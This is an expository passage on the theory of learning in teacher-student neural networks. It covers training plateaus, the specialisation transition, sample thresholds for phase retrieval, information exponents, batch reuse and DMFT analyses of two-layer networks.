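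which is close to 2πk for large k. The plateau ends when the difference is comparable to the overlaps themselves, so it lasts for a time of about

(τ/η) ln(R/r₀).

With three units and η = 0.1, each tenfold reduction of the initial asymmetry adds 500 to t, or 500d examples. For an initial asymmetry of 10⁻¹², the formula gives a plateau length of about 5,700 in units of t. This is much longer than the plateau in a network of realistic size, because random initial weights have overlaps of order 1/√d, so an asymmetry of 10⁻¹² corresponds to an input dimension of 10²⁴. At d = 1,000, the initial asymmetry is about 0.03 and the plateau lasts for about 450. Increasing d a hundredfold lengthens it by 500.

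A finite network always escapes the plateau, but the time this takes grows with the logarithm of d, so the plateau would never end in the limit of infinite d. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) also reports that the escape time depends logarithmically on the variance of the initial overlaps. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) reports that escape remains exponential for inputs whose variances follow a power law.

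Similar teacher units are harder to distinguish. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry among the student's hidden units as the teacher's weight vectors become more correlated.

A larger learning rate shortens the plateau but also strengthens the η² term. In *The Theory of On-Line Learning*, Saad reviews calculations of the learning-rate schedule that gives the largest total reduction in error. With that schedule, the time on the plateau grows as k^(8/3). Since τ/η grows as k/η, the best learning rate on the plateau must fall roughly as k^(−5/3), faster than the 1/k needed for convergence at the end.

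Natural gradient descent reduces the time to k². It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change of the weights affects the output. Inoue and colleagues found no plateau with this method in the limit of small learning rates, however correlated the teacher's units were. Its drawback is the computation needed to estimate and invert the Fisher matrix, which has as many rows as the network has weights.

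### Students larger or smaller than the teacher

In Saad's example with k larger than m, a student with three hidden units learns from a noiseless teacher with two. Two of the student's units each align with a different teacher unit, the third unit's weights shrink to zero, and the student comes to generalise perfectly.

With label noise, the spare units do harm. Goldt and colleagues calculated the final error of one-pass training for weak noise and a small learning rate:

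ε = (ησ²/2π)(k − m + m/√3).

The formula follows from the weight fluctuations caused by fitting the label noise. As in the one-pass linear network, each weight fluctuates with a variance of about ησ²/2 when η is small, so each hidden unit adds (ησ²/4)⟨g′(a)²⟩ to the error. A spare unit has weights near zero, which keep its input near zero, where the erf function is steepest. The fluctuations therefore change its output more, and it adds √3 times as much error as a unit that matches a teacher unit. For a two-unit teacher, a student with four units has 2.7 times the error of a student with two.

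The same rule gives ησ²k/4 for linear units, which matches the result of Goldt and colleagues. Extra linear units don't enlarge the set of functions the student can represent, but they still pick up noise. The simulations with ReLU networks followed the same proportionality to ησ²(k − m), although the student's units did not specialise one to one and each kept some overlap with every teacher unit.

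In erf networks, lowering the learning rate for larger students as η = 1/k still lets the error rise with k before it levels off. Training also takes longer and therefore needs more examples. Averaging the gradient over up to about 100 examples lowers the error but leaves its growth with k unchanged. Weight decay increased the error in all the simulations. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits, still labelled by a random teacher, gave the same dependence on k.

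But the result depends on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Goldt and colleagues also trained students on fixed sets with d = 784 and m = 4. With 50d examples, nonlinear students of the teacher's size did best. With 4d examples, or one per teacher weight, students larger than the teacher did best, which one-pass theory does not explain. Linear networks did best with a single hidden unit in both cases.

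What the spare units learn also depends on the fixed output weights. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, a different pair of student units imitates each of the two teacher units, which requires student output weights half as large as the teacher's. The height of the plateau there does not depend on k, but its length is proportional to k.

A student with too few hidden units can't reach zero error even without noise. For large k, Saad and Solla's result gives an error of about 0.0075, or (π − 3)/(6π), for each missing unit. This is the error due to the nonlinear part of one unit's output, so the existing units make up for the linear part of the missing ones but not the nonlinear part.

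### The specialisation transition in equilibrium

Now keep the n examples fixed and choose a student from the Gibbs distribution. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, used the same high-temperature limit as in the perceptron section. They set k = m, fixed the length of every student vector at √d, and divided the outputs by √k. Write R for the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit, S for its overlap with any other, and Δ = R − S for the degree of specialisation. With A = βn/(kd), the typical student minimises

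f = Akε − s,

where s is again the entropy, now divided by d rather than by the number of weights.

For large k, the student first learns the linear part of the teacher, at a number of examples proportional to d/β. At that stage R = S = 1/k. Now let Δ increase while R + (k − 1)S stays at 1, so that the linear part remains correct. Expanding the formulas of Biehl and colleagues for small Δ gives

f ≈ constant + (k/2 − A/(8π))Δ² − AkΔ³/(24π).

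The k/2 represents the loss of entropy from specialisation, since few students have every unit aligned with a different teacher unit. The terms with A represent the gain from a lower error. When the units are nearly alike, a little specialisation lowers the error only slightly, so at A of order 1 the entropy loss outweighs this gain and the unspecialised state is a local minimum. Because of the cubic term, a large Δ becomes favourable at a smaller A than a small Δ does. A second minimum therefore appears away from the first, and the equilibrium state jumps to it at a critical A in a first-order transition.

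With two hidden units, specialisation grows continuously from zero. Exchanging the two teacher units turns Δ into −Δ without changing f, so f has no cubic term in Δ. The table lists the values of A that Biehl and colleagues found.

| Hidden units | Specialised minimum appears | Specialised state takes over | Unspecialised minimum disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 (continuous) | 23.7 | 23.7 |
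| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Large k | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πk |

For large k, Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.76 at the transition, and the error falls by 41%. Specialisation becomes favourable at a number of examples n proportional to kd/β, but the unspecialised state remains locally stable until n reaches 4πk²d/β. Monte Carlo simulations with d = 50, two or four hidden units and β = 0.8 showed both specialised and unspecialised states.

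Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1998), in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines*, then did the replica calculation for large k at any temperature and again found a first-order transition. The unspecialised state has an error of 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015 at every temperature and remains locally stable however large n/(kd) is, which agrees with a limit of 4πk/β that grows with k. At zero temperature the student jumps to perfect generalisation at n = kd, where the number of examples equals the number of weights. This jump can occur without discrete weights because each noiseless real-valued label gives an exact equation for the weights.

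Ahr and colleagues found a second transition, within the unspecialised state. At β = 100 and n/(kd) ≈ 6.2, the hidden units of different students trained on the same data become alike, but they don't align with the teacher's, and the generalisation error doesn't change. Ahr and colleagues suspected that their replica-symmetric description of this transition was incomplete.

A test of whether the theory applies to ordinary training used SGD on a stored set of 7,500 examples, five per weight, with d = 150 and k = 10. SGD has no temperature, so its results couldn't be compared with the theory at a given β. But if the probability of reaching a student depends only on its training error, training and generalisation error should be related as they are in the Gibbs distribution. On the plateaus of the SGD runs, the two errors lay close to the predicted curves, on both the specialised and the unspecialised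 branch. The agreement broke down for learning rates above about 2.

### Other activation functions and ordinary loss minimisation

The calculations from the 1990s fixed the lengths of the student's weight vectors, which gives the student information it normally lacks. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues replace this constraint with weight decay of strength λ and allow general activation functions and losses. They still fix the output weights at the teacher's values, and they use a bias to remove the average output, which would otherwise grow with k for activations such as ReLU.

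The calculation first takes d and n to infinity at fixed k, which leaves a free energy that depends on k × k matrices of overlaps. It then takes k to be large. The extension to widths that grow as d raised to a power less than 1 is presented as heuristic.

There are three matrices: the overlaps between teacher and student, those between two copies of the student, and those within one copy. Replica symmetry makes them the same for every copy or pair of copies, but each still has k² entries. The hidden units are interchangeable, so the authors assume that each matrix has one value on its diagonal and another off it. The teacher–student matrix, for example, is

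M = M_d I + (M_a/k) J,

where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. M_d measures specialisation, and M_a the overlap that all pairs of units share. The factor 1/k is necessary because the output contains k(k − 1) pairs of different units, and larger correlations would make its variance diverge. Six numbers remain in total, whatever the activation function.

If n is proportional to d only, M_d is zero. The high-temperature formula above suggests the reason: specialising all k units has an entropy cost proportional to kd, and a number of examples proportional to d can't outweigh it when k is large. Specialisation requires n proportional to kd. At that scale the equations have three kinds of solution:

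- In the permutation-symmetric solution, the student's units are not tied to individual teacher units, nor to individual units of another student trained on the same data.
- In the memorisation solution, two students trained on the same data have matching units, but these don't match the teacher's. The second transition of Ahr and colleagues led to a state of this kind.
- In the specialised solution, the student's units match the teacher's.

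With the activation x², ten hidden units, β = 10 and λ = 0.1, only the symmetric solution exists up to n/(kd) ≈ 0.7. At that point the other two solutions appear, and the specialised one becomes the equilibrium state. The activation function also determines whether the transition is sudden. Erf networks specialise suddenly at every temperature studied. ReLU networks specialise continuously at β = 10 but suddenly at low temperature. An earlier approximation, valid only at high temperature, did not predict the sudden transition in ReLU networks.

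The best weight decay λ is also discontinuous in the number of examples. Before there are enough examples for a Bayes-optimal student to specialise, a large λ is best because it keeps the student in the symmetric state and stops it from memorising. Beyond that point, λ must be much smaller so that the student's units can align with the teacher's, but still large enough to prevent memorisation. For the linear network in the earlier sections, the best λ equalled the noise variance at every sample ratio.

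### Tests with Langevin dynamics and gradient descent

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues tested the theory on networks with d = 500 and k = 10 (5,000 weights) and noiseless labels. They started Langevin dynamics either from random weights or from the teacher's weights plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.7, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.82 with the teacher. For each number of examples, they used one data set, averaged over 500 sampled students, and measured the error on 1,000 new inputs.

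At β = 10, the measured errors and overlaps lay close to the theoretical curves, even though the theory assumes large k and the networks had only ten hidden units. In erf networks, runs that started near the teacher followed the specialised solution from the point where it first appears, before it becomes the equilibrium state. Those that started from random weights stayed unspecialised past the transition and reached the specialised solution only with more examples.

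For ordinary loss minimisation, the zero-temperature theory was compared with Langevin dynamics at β = 10⁴ and with plain gradient descent, using λ = 0.01. With few examples, gradient descent from random weights matched the error of the memorisation solution. The match is surprisingly good, since gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a typical minimum of a non-convex loss. Gradient descent began to specialise only at n/(kd) ≈ 2.3 for ReLU and 2.5 for erf networks, or about 11,500 and 12,500 examples, whereas the Bayes-optimal error is zero from 5,000 examples on. Each point comes from a single run on one data set, so the exact values of the two thresholds are uncertain.

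The paper suggests that gradient descent ends up in atypical students that the calculation doesn't describe, and that replica symmetry breaking may be needed to explain the delay. The equilibrium theory identifies the states in which training can end up, but not which one a given run will reach. In each regime, training from at least one of the two starting points reached one of these states.

Some runs that started near the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest average error achievable from the data alone. The starting weights contained information about the teacher, and the runs were too short to lose it. Such runs show that a specialised state exists and persists throughout the simulation, but not that it is the equilibrium state. The classification simulations all started near the teacher, so they don't test whether training can find the specialised state.

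The paper's introduction describes sampling between the transition and these higher thresholds as exponentially slow, which would make this region a hard phase like that of the ±1 perceptron. The simulations, some of which took up to 58 hours, show only that runs from random starts failed to reach equilibrium at one network size. Measuring how the time grows would require several sizes. The theoretical argument for an exponential time is based on the free-energy barrier between the two minima. The high-temperature formula for large k gives a barrier height of about 0.028 per weight at the transition. With 5,000 weights, a student at the top of the barrier is then about 10⁶⁰ times less likely than one in either minimum, and Langevin dynamics has to pass through such students to get from one minimum to the other.

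### Why the plateau ends and the metastable state persists

Biehl and colleagues describe the equilibrium transitions as the counterparts of the plateaus in one-pass training. Both arise from the exchange symmetry of the hidden units. On the plateau and in the unspecialised equilibrium state, the student has learned the linear part of the teacher, and every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit.

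However, the plateau has half the error of the unspecialised equilibrium state. With outputs divided by √k, the errors for large k are 0.0075 and 0.015. In the equilibrium calculation, the student's weight vectors are as long as the teacher's, so its units are just as nonlinear, but their nonlinear parts are unrelated to the teacher's and add another 0.0075 of error. In one-pass training with small steps, the vectors shrink to 1/√(2k − 1) of the teacher's length, so the units become almost linear and add very little of this error.

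The difference in stability follows from the expansion of f. The error alone decreases as Δ moves away from zero. One-pass training with small steps follows the gradient of this error, so the unspecialised point is a saddle, where changes that spoil the linear fit die out and differences between the units grow. The free energy also contains the entropy term kΔ²/2. When A is below 4πk, this term exceeds the decrease in error, so the free energy rises as Δ moves away from zero. In this range, the thermal noise in Langevin training scatters small alignments faster than the gradient builds them up.

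With three hidden units and η = 0.1, doubling the input dimension d therefore lengthens the plateau by about 75 units of t, whereas doubling d squares the waiting time to escape if there is a barrier proportional to d.

Plain gradient descent has no thermal noise, so entropy can't have delayed specialisation in the experiments of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues. The obstacle there is the stored training set. Its loss differs from the generalisation error, and the student can lower it by fitting individual examples without aligning its units with the teacher's. One-pass training avoids this but needs far more data. By the estimate above, a student with three hidden units, d = 1,000 and η = 0.1 leaves the plateau after about 150 examples per weight, compared with about 2.5 for gradient descent on the stored set with ten hidden units.

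## Phase retrieval: how many examples are needed to find a hidden direction

A symmetry can hold up learning even when the teacher has only one unit. In phase retrieval, the label is the square of the teacher's output:

y = b², with b = u·x/√d.

The teachers u and −u produce the same labels, so the student can find u only up to its sign. Labels |b| would carry the same information as b². The name "phase retrieval" comes from imaging, where a detector records the intensity of a wave but not its phase.

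Both weight vectors have length √d, so R is the cosine of the angle between them, and the student outputs a², where a = w·x/√d. Its average squared error on a new input is 4(1 − R²). A randomly chosen student has an R of about ±1/√d. With a million weights, its error is only about a millionth below the maximum, and the slope of the error with respect to R is close to zero, so the student starts with almost no signal about the teacher's direction. The thresholds below, for getting any signal or for finding the teacher exactly, assume Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels.

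### What the data determine

For a teacher with Gaussian weights, the perceptron's saddle-point equation carries over:

1/(1 − q) = 1 + αJ(q).

q is again the overlap between the teacher and a draw from the posterior, once we have fixed the sign. Only J(q), the contribution of the examples, is different, and we can calculate it by hand for small q.

Suppose the other examples predict that b has mean m and variance 1 − q, where m varies between inputs with variance q. The label reveals |b|, so only the sign of b remains uncertain. Weighting the two signs by their probabilities gives the new mean |b| tanh(m|b|/(1 − q)), which is close to mb² for small q. The label has thus moved the mean by m(b² − 1). The average square of this shift is 2q, because m² averages q and (b² − 1)² averages 2. So J(q) ≈ 2q, and the saddle-point equation becomes

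q ≈ 2αq.

The threshold for weak recovery, meaning an overlap that stays above zero as d grows, is α = ½. A small overlap reinforces itself and grows when α is above ½, but shrinks to zero when α is below ½, in which case no method does better than guessing. Label noise would raise the threshold, because a noisy label gives only partial information about b².

Near perfect recovery, the sign of b is almost always clear. Each label then works like a noiseless linear measurement, with J(q) ≈ 1/(1 − q), and d examples are enough to determine the teacher. But a solution with imperfect overlap exists up to α ≈ 1.13, and approximate message passing (AMP) converges to it. The interval from 1 to 1.13 is therefore a hard phase, about half as wide as that of the ±1 perceptron. Barbier and colleagues' proof of the replica formula also covers these thresholds.

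In the infinite-size limit, AMP started at random has q = 0 and stays there, and the classical proofs cover only a fixed number of iterations, so they don't explain how AMP gets started. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) analyzes more iterations. Early on, each iteration multiplies the overlap by about √(2α) and adds a random amount of order 1/√d, the same order as the initial overlap. For α above ½, the overlap reaches order 1 after roughly ln d/ln(2α) iterations. With a million weights, that is about 20 iterations at α = 1 and about 145 at α = 0.55. AMP ends at a cosine of about 0.92 with the teacher when α is just below 1.13, and gets arbitrarily close to the teacher when α is above 1.13.

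In this early phase, AMP approximates a spectral method. Spectral methods take the leading eigenvector of a matrix Σ T(y) x xᵀ, where T is some function of the label, and use it as an estimate of u. The best choice is

T(y) = (y − 1)/(√(2α) + y − 1),

which also works from α = ½ on. T never exceeds 1, so a single example with a huge label can't dominate the matrix. Gradient descent often lacks this protection.

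### One pass and the information exponent

To see how slowly one-pass training picks up the signal, we need the Hermite polynomials: He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and so on. Any activation function g with finite variance under Gaussian inputs has a Hermite expansion g(z) = Σ c_k He_k(z). If a and b are standard Gaussian variables with covariance R, the average of He_j(a)He_k(b) is k!R^k for j = k and zero otherwise. Hence

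U(R) = ⟨g(a)g(b)⟩ = Σ k! c_k² R^k.

The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. It is 1 for tanh and 3 for He₃. For the square it is 2, because z² = 1 + He₂(z).

Now train on the correlation loss −y·g(a), rescaling w to length √d after every step. On average, and with the length fixed, its gradient points in the same direction as that of the squared loss. The update before rescaling is w ← w + (η/√d) y g′(a) x, and the overlap obeys

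dR/dt = η(1 − R²)U′(R) − ½η²VR, with V = ⟨(y g′(a))²⟩.

The first term aligns the student with the teacher. The second arises because the random part of each step lengthens w, and the rescaling then shrinks its component along the teacher. For g(z) = z² and small R we have U′(R) = 4R and V = 12, so

dR/dt ≈ (4η − 6η²)R.

The overlap grows exponentially, at a rate of at most 2/3, for η = 1/3. To grow from 1/√d to order 1 takes a time of about (½ ln d)/(2/3), so

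n ≈ ¾ d ln d.

Escape takes about 5 examples per weight at d = 1,000 and 10 at d = 1,000,000. The random part of the steps also moves R by order 1/√d, which changes the escape time by a constant but doesn't affect how it grows with d. At η = 1/3 the overlap stops growing at R² = 1/6, so increasing it further requires a lower learning rate.

A better update reduces the number of examples needed only by a constant factor. Replacing y with y − 1 raises the largest growth rate to 1 and reduces the number of examples to ½ d ln d. No other update that adds a multiple of x to the weights does better near R = 0.

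The same equation explains the results for other values of the information exponent k. For k = 1, U′(0) is positive and the student gets its first overlap in a time of order 1. For k ≥ 3, the aligning term is proportional to ηR^(k−1), and it exceeds the rescaling term only if η is at most of order R^(k−2), which is d^(−(k−2)/2) at the start. The escape then takes a time of order d^(k−2), or d^(k−1) examples. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) introduced the information exponent and proved nearly sharp thresholds of this kind. Except for the easiest targets, the initial search uses almost all the data.

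In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) also give a lower bound: one-pass training on the correlation loss with an exponent of 2 needs at least order d log d examples for any learning rate up to the largest stable one. They add that a bound for all batch sizes and learning-rate schedules would be hard to prove. Such a bound can't hold for every algorithm that sees each example once, since one could add up the spectral matrix as the examples arrive, though this takes as much memory as recursive least squares.

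### Using each batch twice

For some targets, a second look at the same examples saves far more than a logarithm. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, studied gradient steps on batches of order d examples. One step on such a batch shifts the student's pre-activation on each example by an amount that depends on the example's own label, roughly ηy g′(a). When the example returns, its gradient contains

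y g′(a + ηy g′(a)) = y g′(a) + ηy² g′(a)g″(a) + …

and the later terms contain higher powers of y. The second step therefore trains the student on transformed labels as well as the original ones.

For the target y = He₃(b), the label has no linear correlation with the teacher's pre-activation b (⟨yb⟩ = 0), and one-pass SGD needs order d² examples. The cube of the label is correlated with b (⟨y³b⟩ = 324), so when the gradient contains this cube, the target behaves as if its exponent were 1. In simulations with d = 5,000 and n = 3d, a single ReLU unit reached a clearly non-zero overlap after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. Dandi and colleagues used DMFT to prove that two steps on the same batch suffice for a broad class of targets, which disproved a conjecture that reusing a batch could help only to a limited extent.

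The learning rate has to be large enough for this. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated how the required number of examples depends on the learning rate of the first step on each batch. If that rate is too small, the terms with y² and y³ are negligible and the required number returns to d^(k−1). If it is large enough, the number depends instead on the generative exponent, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Tsiolis and colleagues also produced a y² term in the update without reusing examples, by training the output weight before the hidden weights at each step.

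The effect of very small steps on a stored set is less clear. Dandi and colleagues expect the same benefit, since the student's pre-activations also become correlated with the labels in that case. But Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best proven bounds for it still depend on the information exponent.

The trick fails for phase retrieval because every function of b² is even in b. So ⟨T(y)b⟩ = 0 for any T, and the generative exponent is still 2. Dandi and colleagues proved that a student learning such a target gains no overlap in any fixed number of steps, however often it reuses the batch. They saw the same result in simulations with He₄, another even target.

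Each step can only multiply the student's current overlap with the hidden direction by a constant factor, so raising the overlap from 1/√d to order 1 takes about log d steps. If the student draws a new batch of order d examples every one or two steps, it still needs order d log d examples in total. To remove the factor of log d, it has to use the same examples about log d times.

### The whole training set at every step

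Kovačević and colleagues asked whether full-batch training, which does exactly that, gets by with order d examples. Their first answer was no. With the correlation loss and g(z) = z², gradient flow on the sphere is a power iteration on the fixed matrix

A = (2/n) Σ y x xᵀ,

and it ends at the leading eigenvector. With unlimited data, A has the eigenvalue 6 in the teacher's direction and 2 in all others, so the student would find the teacher. With n examples, however, the largest label is about 2 ln n. That one example contributes an eigenvalue of roughly (2/n) × 2 ln n × d = 4 ln n/α in the direction of its own input. The teacher's eigenvalue is larger only if α exceeds about ⅔ ln n. Below that, the student aligns with the example that has the largest label. Kovačević and colleagues proved that the final overlap tends to zero whenever n grows more slowly than d log d, even with unlimited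 training time. Reusing the data gains nothing here.

Truncating the activation removes the obstacle, which is the unbounded label. Suppose the teacher and student both use an activation that equals z² while z² is below a constant M and levels off above it. The information exponent is still 2, so the lower bound for one-pass training still applies, but n ≥ CM⁴d examples are now enough for full-batch gradient flow, where C doesn't depend on d. The final overlap is then at least 1 − C′(e^(−M/2) + (d/n)^(1/5)), where C′ is another constant. In simulations with M = 8, the learning curves for different d mostly coincided, whereas without truncation the required n/d grew in proportion to log d.

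The matrix A now depends on the current student, because truncation sets the gradient to zero on inputs where the student's output is large. The proof shows that, for every student, the two largest eigenvalues of A stay close to 6 and 2 and the leading eigenvector points nearly at the teacher. A student started at random then reaches the teacher with probability 1, but the proof does not bound how long this takes.

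A second theorem shows that, for the squared loss and extremely small initial weights, order d examples and about log d steps are enough for exact recovery. While the weights are small, the student's output is negligible, so gradient descent again acts like power iteration on A. The student's weights first align with the teacher's and later reach the right length, after which the error falls geometrically to zero. Full-batch training therefore also has a logarithmic factor, but in the number of steps rather than the number of examples.

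### The states that trap gradient descent

These theorems leave the constant C unspecified, and starting from tiny weights helps the student overcome a difficulty that arises in ordinary training. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, studied the squared loss ½ Σ (a² − b²)² with randomly initialised students of fixed length √d. In networks with d = 16,384, the training loss quickly fell to a plateau. It stayed there at α = 6, but at α = 18 and 24 it soon dropped to zero, with perfect generalisation. At α = 12, only some runs succeeded.

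To identify the plateau, they shuffled the labels, which leaves no teacher to find, and the loss settled at the same level as the plateau. Physicists call the students at this level threshold states. They are the most numerous minima, and they are marginal, meaning the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is zero.

The Hessian determines whether the student can leave. Each example contributes a term (6a² − 2b²)xxᵀ. The factor is negative if the label is more than three times the student's output, and such inputs tend to have large components along the teacher. At a random start with unlimited data, and allowing for the fixed length of w, the average curvature per example is −4 in the teacher's direction and zero in all others. With a finite α, the random choice of examples spreads the zeros into a continuous band of eigenvalues. The teacher's direction can be distinguished only if its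 eigenvalue lies outside the band, which happens abruptly at a critical α. This is called a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

In the threshold states, the band of eigenvalues begins at zero, so an eigenvalue that drops below it is negative. The trap then has one downhill direction, which points towards the teacher. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues observed this in a run with d = 2,048 and α = 10. The smallest eigenvalue separated from the rest just as the loss reached the plateau, and the student then descended to the teacher.

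To calculate the critical α, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues needed the joint distribution of a and b over the training examples in a threshold state. They estimated it with the replica method, which is an equilibrium method, although their question was about training. They used one step of replica symmetry breaking and selected the marginal minima instead of the lowest ones. This gave α ≈ 13.8, but most simulations with up to 8,192 weights succeeded before α ≈ 7. They couldn't explain the difference.

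Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, found a likely reason. They divided each example's loss by 1 + y to keep large labels from producing arbitrarily negative eigenvalues in the Hessian. With this loss, the Hessian at a random start has an informative direction, one that leads downhill towards the teacher, when α is above 1.13. This value matches the AMP threshold, but probably by coincidence, since it depends on the loss. In the threshold states, the Hessian has an informative direction only when α is above 6.55 according to simulations, or 6.9 according to replica calculations. For α between the random-start and threshold-state values, the student starts with an informative direction but loses it during training. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, the direction disappears after a time of 3.

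Escape takes a time of order log d, so in an infinitely large network the direction disappears before the student can use it. But at d = 2,048, the initial overlap is about 0.02 and needs to grow only about fiftyfold. Finite networks therefore succeed well below the theoretical threshold, and this gap shrinks only logarithmically with size. In one successful run with d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, the student's overlap was already about 0.4 when it reached the plateau.

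Two more experiments support this explanation. When Bonnaire and colleagues held the overlap at zero for the first 60,000 steps and then released the student, the success rates for different sizes converged at α ≈ 5.5, much closer to the predicted 6.55. When they instead started the student from the most negative direction of the initial Hessian, it found the teacher at α ≈ 2.14 and above.

### A threshold from DMFT

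*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) replaced the replica estimate with DMFT. DMFT alone predicts that the student learns nothing in any fixed number of steps, because R stays at zero in the limit of large d for every α. But it gives the joint distribution of a and b on the training examples after each step, and this distribution determines the Hessian.

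Write the Hessian as (1/n) Σ G x xᵀ, where G is the second derivative of an example's loss with respect to a. An informative eigenvalue z exists if

z = E[αGb²/(α + G·s(z))]

has a solution that is negative and lies below the band. Here s(z) is the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ in the band. With unlimited data the equation reduces to z = E[Gb²], the average curvature in the teacher's direction. The threshold is the smallest α with such a solution, first at a given step and then in the limit of many steps.

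The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, fixed output weights, and bounded derivatives of the loss and the activation function. Without those bounds, the band could extend to minus infinity, and no eigenvalue could lie below it. The theorem also assumes that the weight vectors and gradients visited in training are linearly independent and, for the long-time limit, that the DMFT process converges. Under these assumptions, the result on the Hessian's spectrum is rigorous. Montanari and Wang stress that they only hypothesize that the threshold also determines whether training succeeds over a time of order log d.

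They tested it on students with one hidden unit and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. For the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the threshold is 4.35 at the random start, 5.85 after ten steps, and about 6.0 in the long run. For the activation 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which resembles z² near zero but is bounded, the threshold rises from 2.0 to about 3.6. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 weights and 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one near these thresholds. A run counted as a success if the cosine between the student's and teacher's weight vectors reached ½.

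In both the DMFT calculation and that of Bonnaire and colleagues, the threshold rises as training proceeds. The student fits individual examples in its first steps, which makes the Hessian less informative about the teacher. Montanari and Wang describe gradient descent as a two-stage spectral method, in which the first steps determine the function of the label and the later ones find the eigenvector. This function is generally not the best one, which explains why the threshold is so far above ½. When the GeLU student started from the best spectral estimate, it needed about a fifth as many examples.

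The two stages also produce grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and generalises only much later. With d = 5,000, a GeLU student learned nothing at α = 5. At α = 10 its training loss fell early, while the test loss stayed high until around step 300. At α = 15 the delay was about 100 steps, and at α = 50 there was almost none. The delay is longest just above the threshold because the negative eigenvalue is close to zero there, so the student leaves the plateau slowly.

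### The thresholds side by side

| Method and goal | Loss | Student activation | Label noise | Required n/d | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, non-zero overlap | any | any | none | 0.5 | proof |
| Any method, exact recovery | any | any | none | 1 | proof |
| AMP, exact recovery | none (uses the posterior) | z² | none | 1.13 | proof |
| One-pass SGD, non-zero overlap | correlation | z², plain or truncated | none | order log d | proof, for stable learning rates |
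| Full batch, non-zero overlap | correlation | z² | none | at least order log d | proof |
| Full batch, non-zero overlap | correlation | truncated z² | none | a constant, value unknown | proof |
| Full batch from tiny weights, exact recovery | squared | truncated z² | none | a constant, value unknown | proof |
| Full batch, exact recovery | squared | z² | none | 13.8 | approximate replica calculation |
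| Full batch, exact recovery | squared, divided by 1 + y | z² | none | 6.55 (replicas: 6.9) | random-matrix theory with simulated input |
| Full batch from a Hessian eigenvector, exact recovery | squared, divided by 1 + y | z² | none | 2.14 | simulation |
| Full batch, non-zero overlap | Huber | GeLU | none | 6.0 | DMFT and a hypothesis about late training |
| Full batch, non-zero overlap | Huber | 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)) | none | 3.6 | DMFT and a hypothesis about late training |

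In the rows with truncation, the teacher's labels are truncated too. Changing only the activation lowers the threshold for the Huber loss from 6.0 to 3.6, and changing only the starting point lowers the threshold for the normalised squared loss from 6.55 to 2.14. The 13.8 for the plain squared loss is the least certain number in the table. Montanari and Wang point out that replica calculations of this type are not exact in general for gradient descent, even in the limit of large d, and nobody has proved that a finite n/d suffices for this loss from an ordinary random start.

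## A two-layer network trained repeatedly on the same noisy examples

In phase retrieval, the student's first steps fit individual examples, which makes the teacher harder to find. In wide two-layer networks, the order can be reversed. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses DMFT to predict that such a network first learns what the labels depend on and fits their noise only much later. The delay grows with the number of hidden units.

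### The model

The student has m hidden units and outputs

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_i g(w_i·x/√d),

where a_i is now an output weight and every w_i has length √d. Unlike in the earlier two-layer models, the output weights train too. The labels depend on one direction u, also of length √d:

y = φ(u·x/√d) + σζ.

The function φ is nonlinear but has a linear component, so the student gains an overlap with u in a time of order 1, without the logarithmic delay of phase retrieval. All output weights start at the same value, and the w_i start in random directions.

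Training is gradient flow on n stored examples. The loss is half the mean squared error, and its gradient is multiplied by n/d, which only sets the unit of time. In the theory, n and d go to infinity first, and then m grows large at a fixed ratio ρ = n/(md). Montanari and Urbani most often plot ρ = 0.3, which gives about 3.3 first-layer weights per example. Errors in this section include the noise and a factor of ½, so the lowest possible test error is σ²/2.

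### Gaussian fitting errors

For a single training example, the fitting error y − f(x) is a random function of the student's weights. Montanari and Urbani replace these n functions by independent Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any set of weights are jointly Gaussian. The means and covariances stay the same. For two settings of the weights, the outputs have covariance

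(1/m²) Σ a_i a′_j h(w_i·w′_j/d),

where h(q) is the average of g(z)g(z′) over standard Gaussian variables with correlation q.

The training loss changes, but the test error remains the same function of the weights because it depends only on means and covariances. In the exact DMFT of a nonlinear network, the residual on a representative example obeys a nonlinear random equation, and one has to average over its solutions repeatedly until the correlation and response functions are consistent. With Gaussian processes, these averages are explicit formulas in h and its derivatives, so a computer can solve the equations by stepping forward in time. The hidden units all start alike, so six functions are enough for any m: the output weight a, the overlap R with u, and the correlation and response functions for one unit with itself and for two different units.

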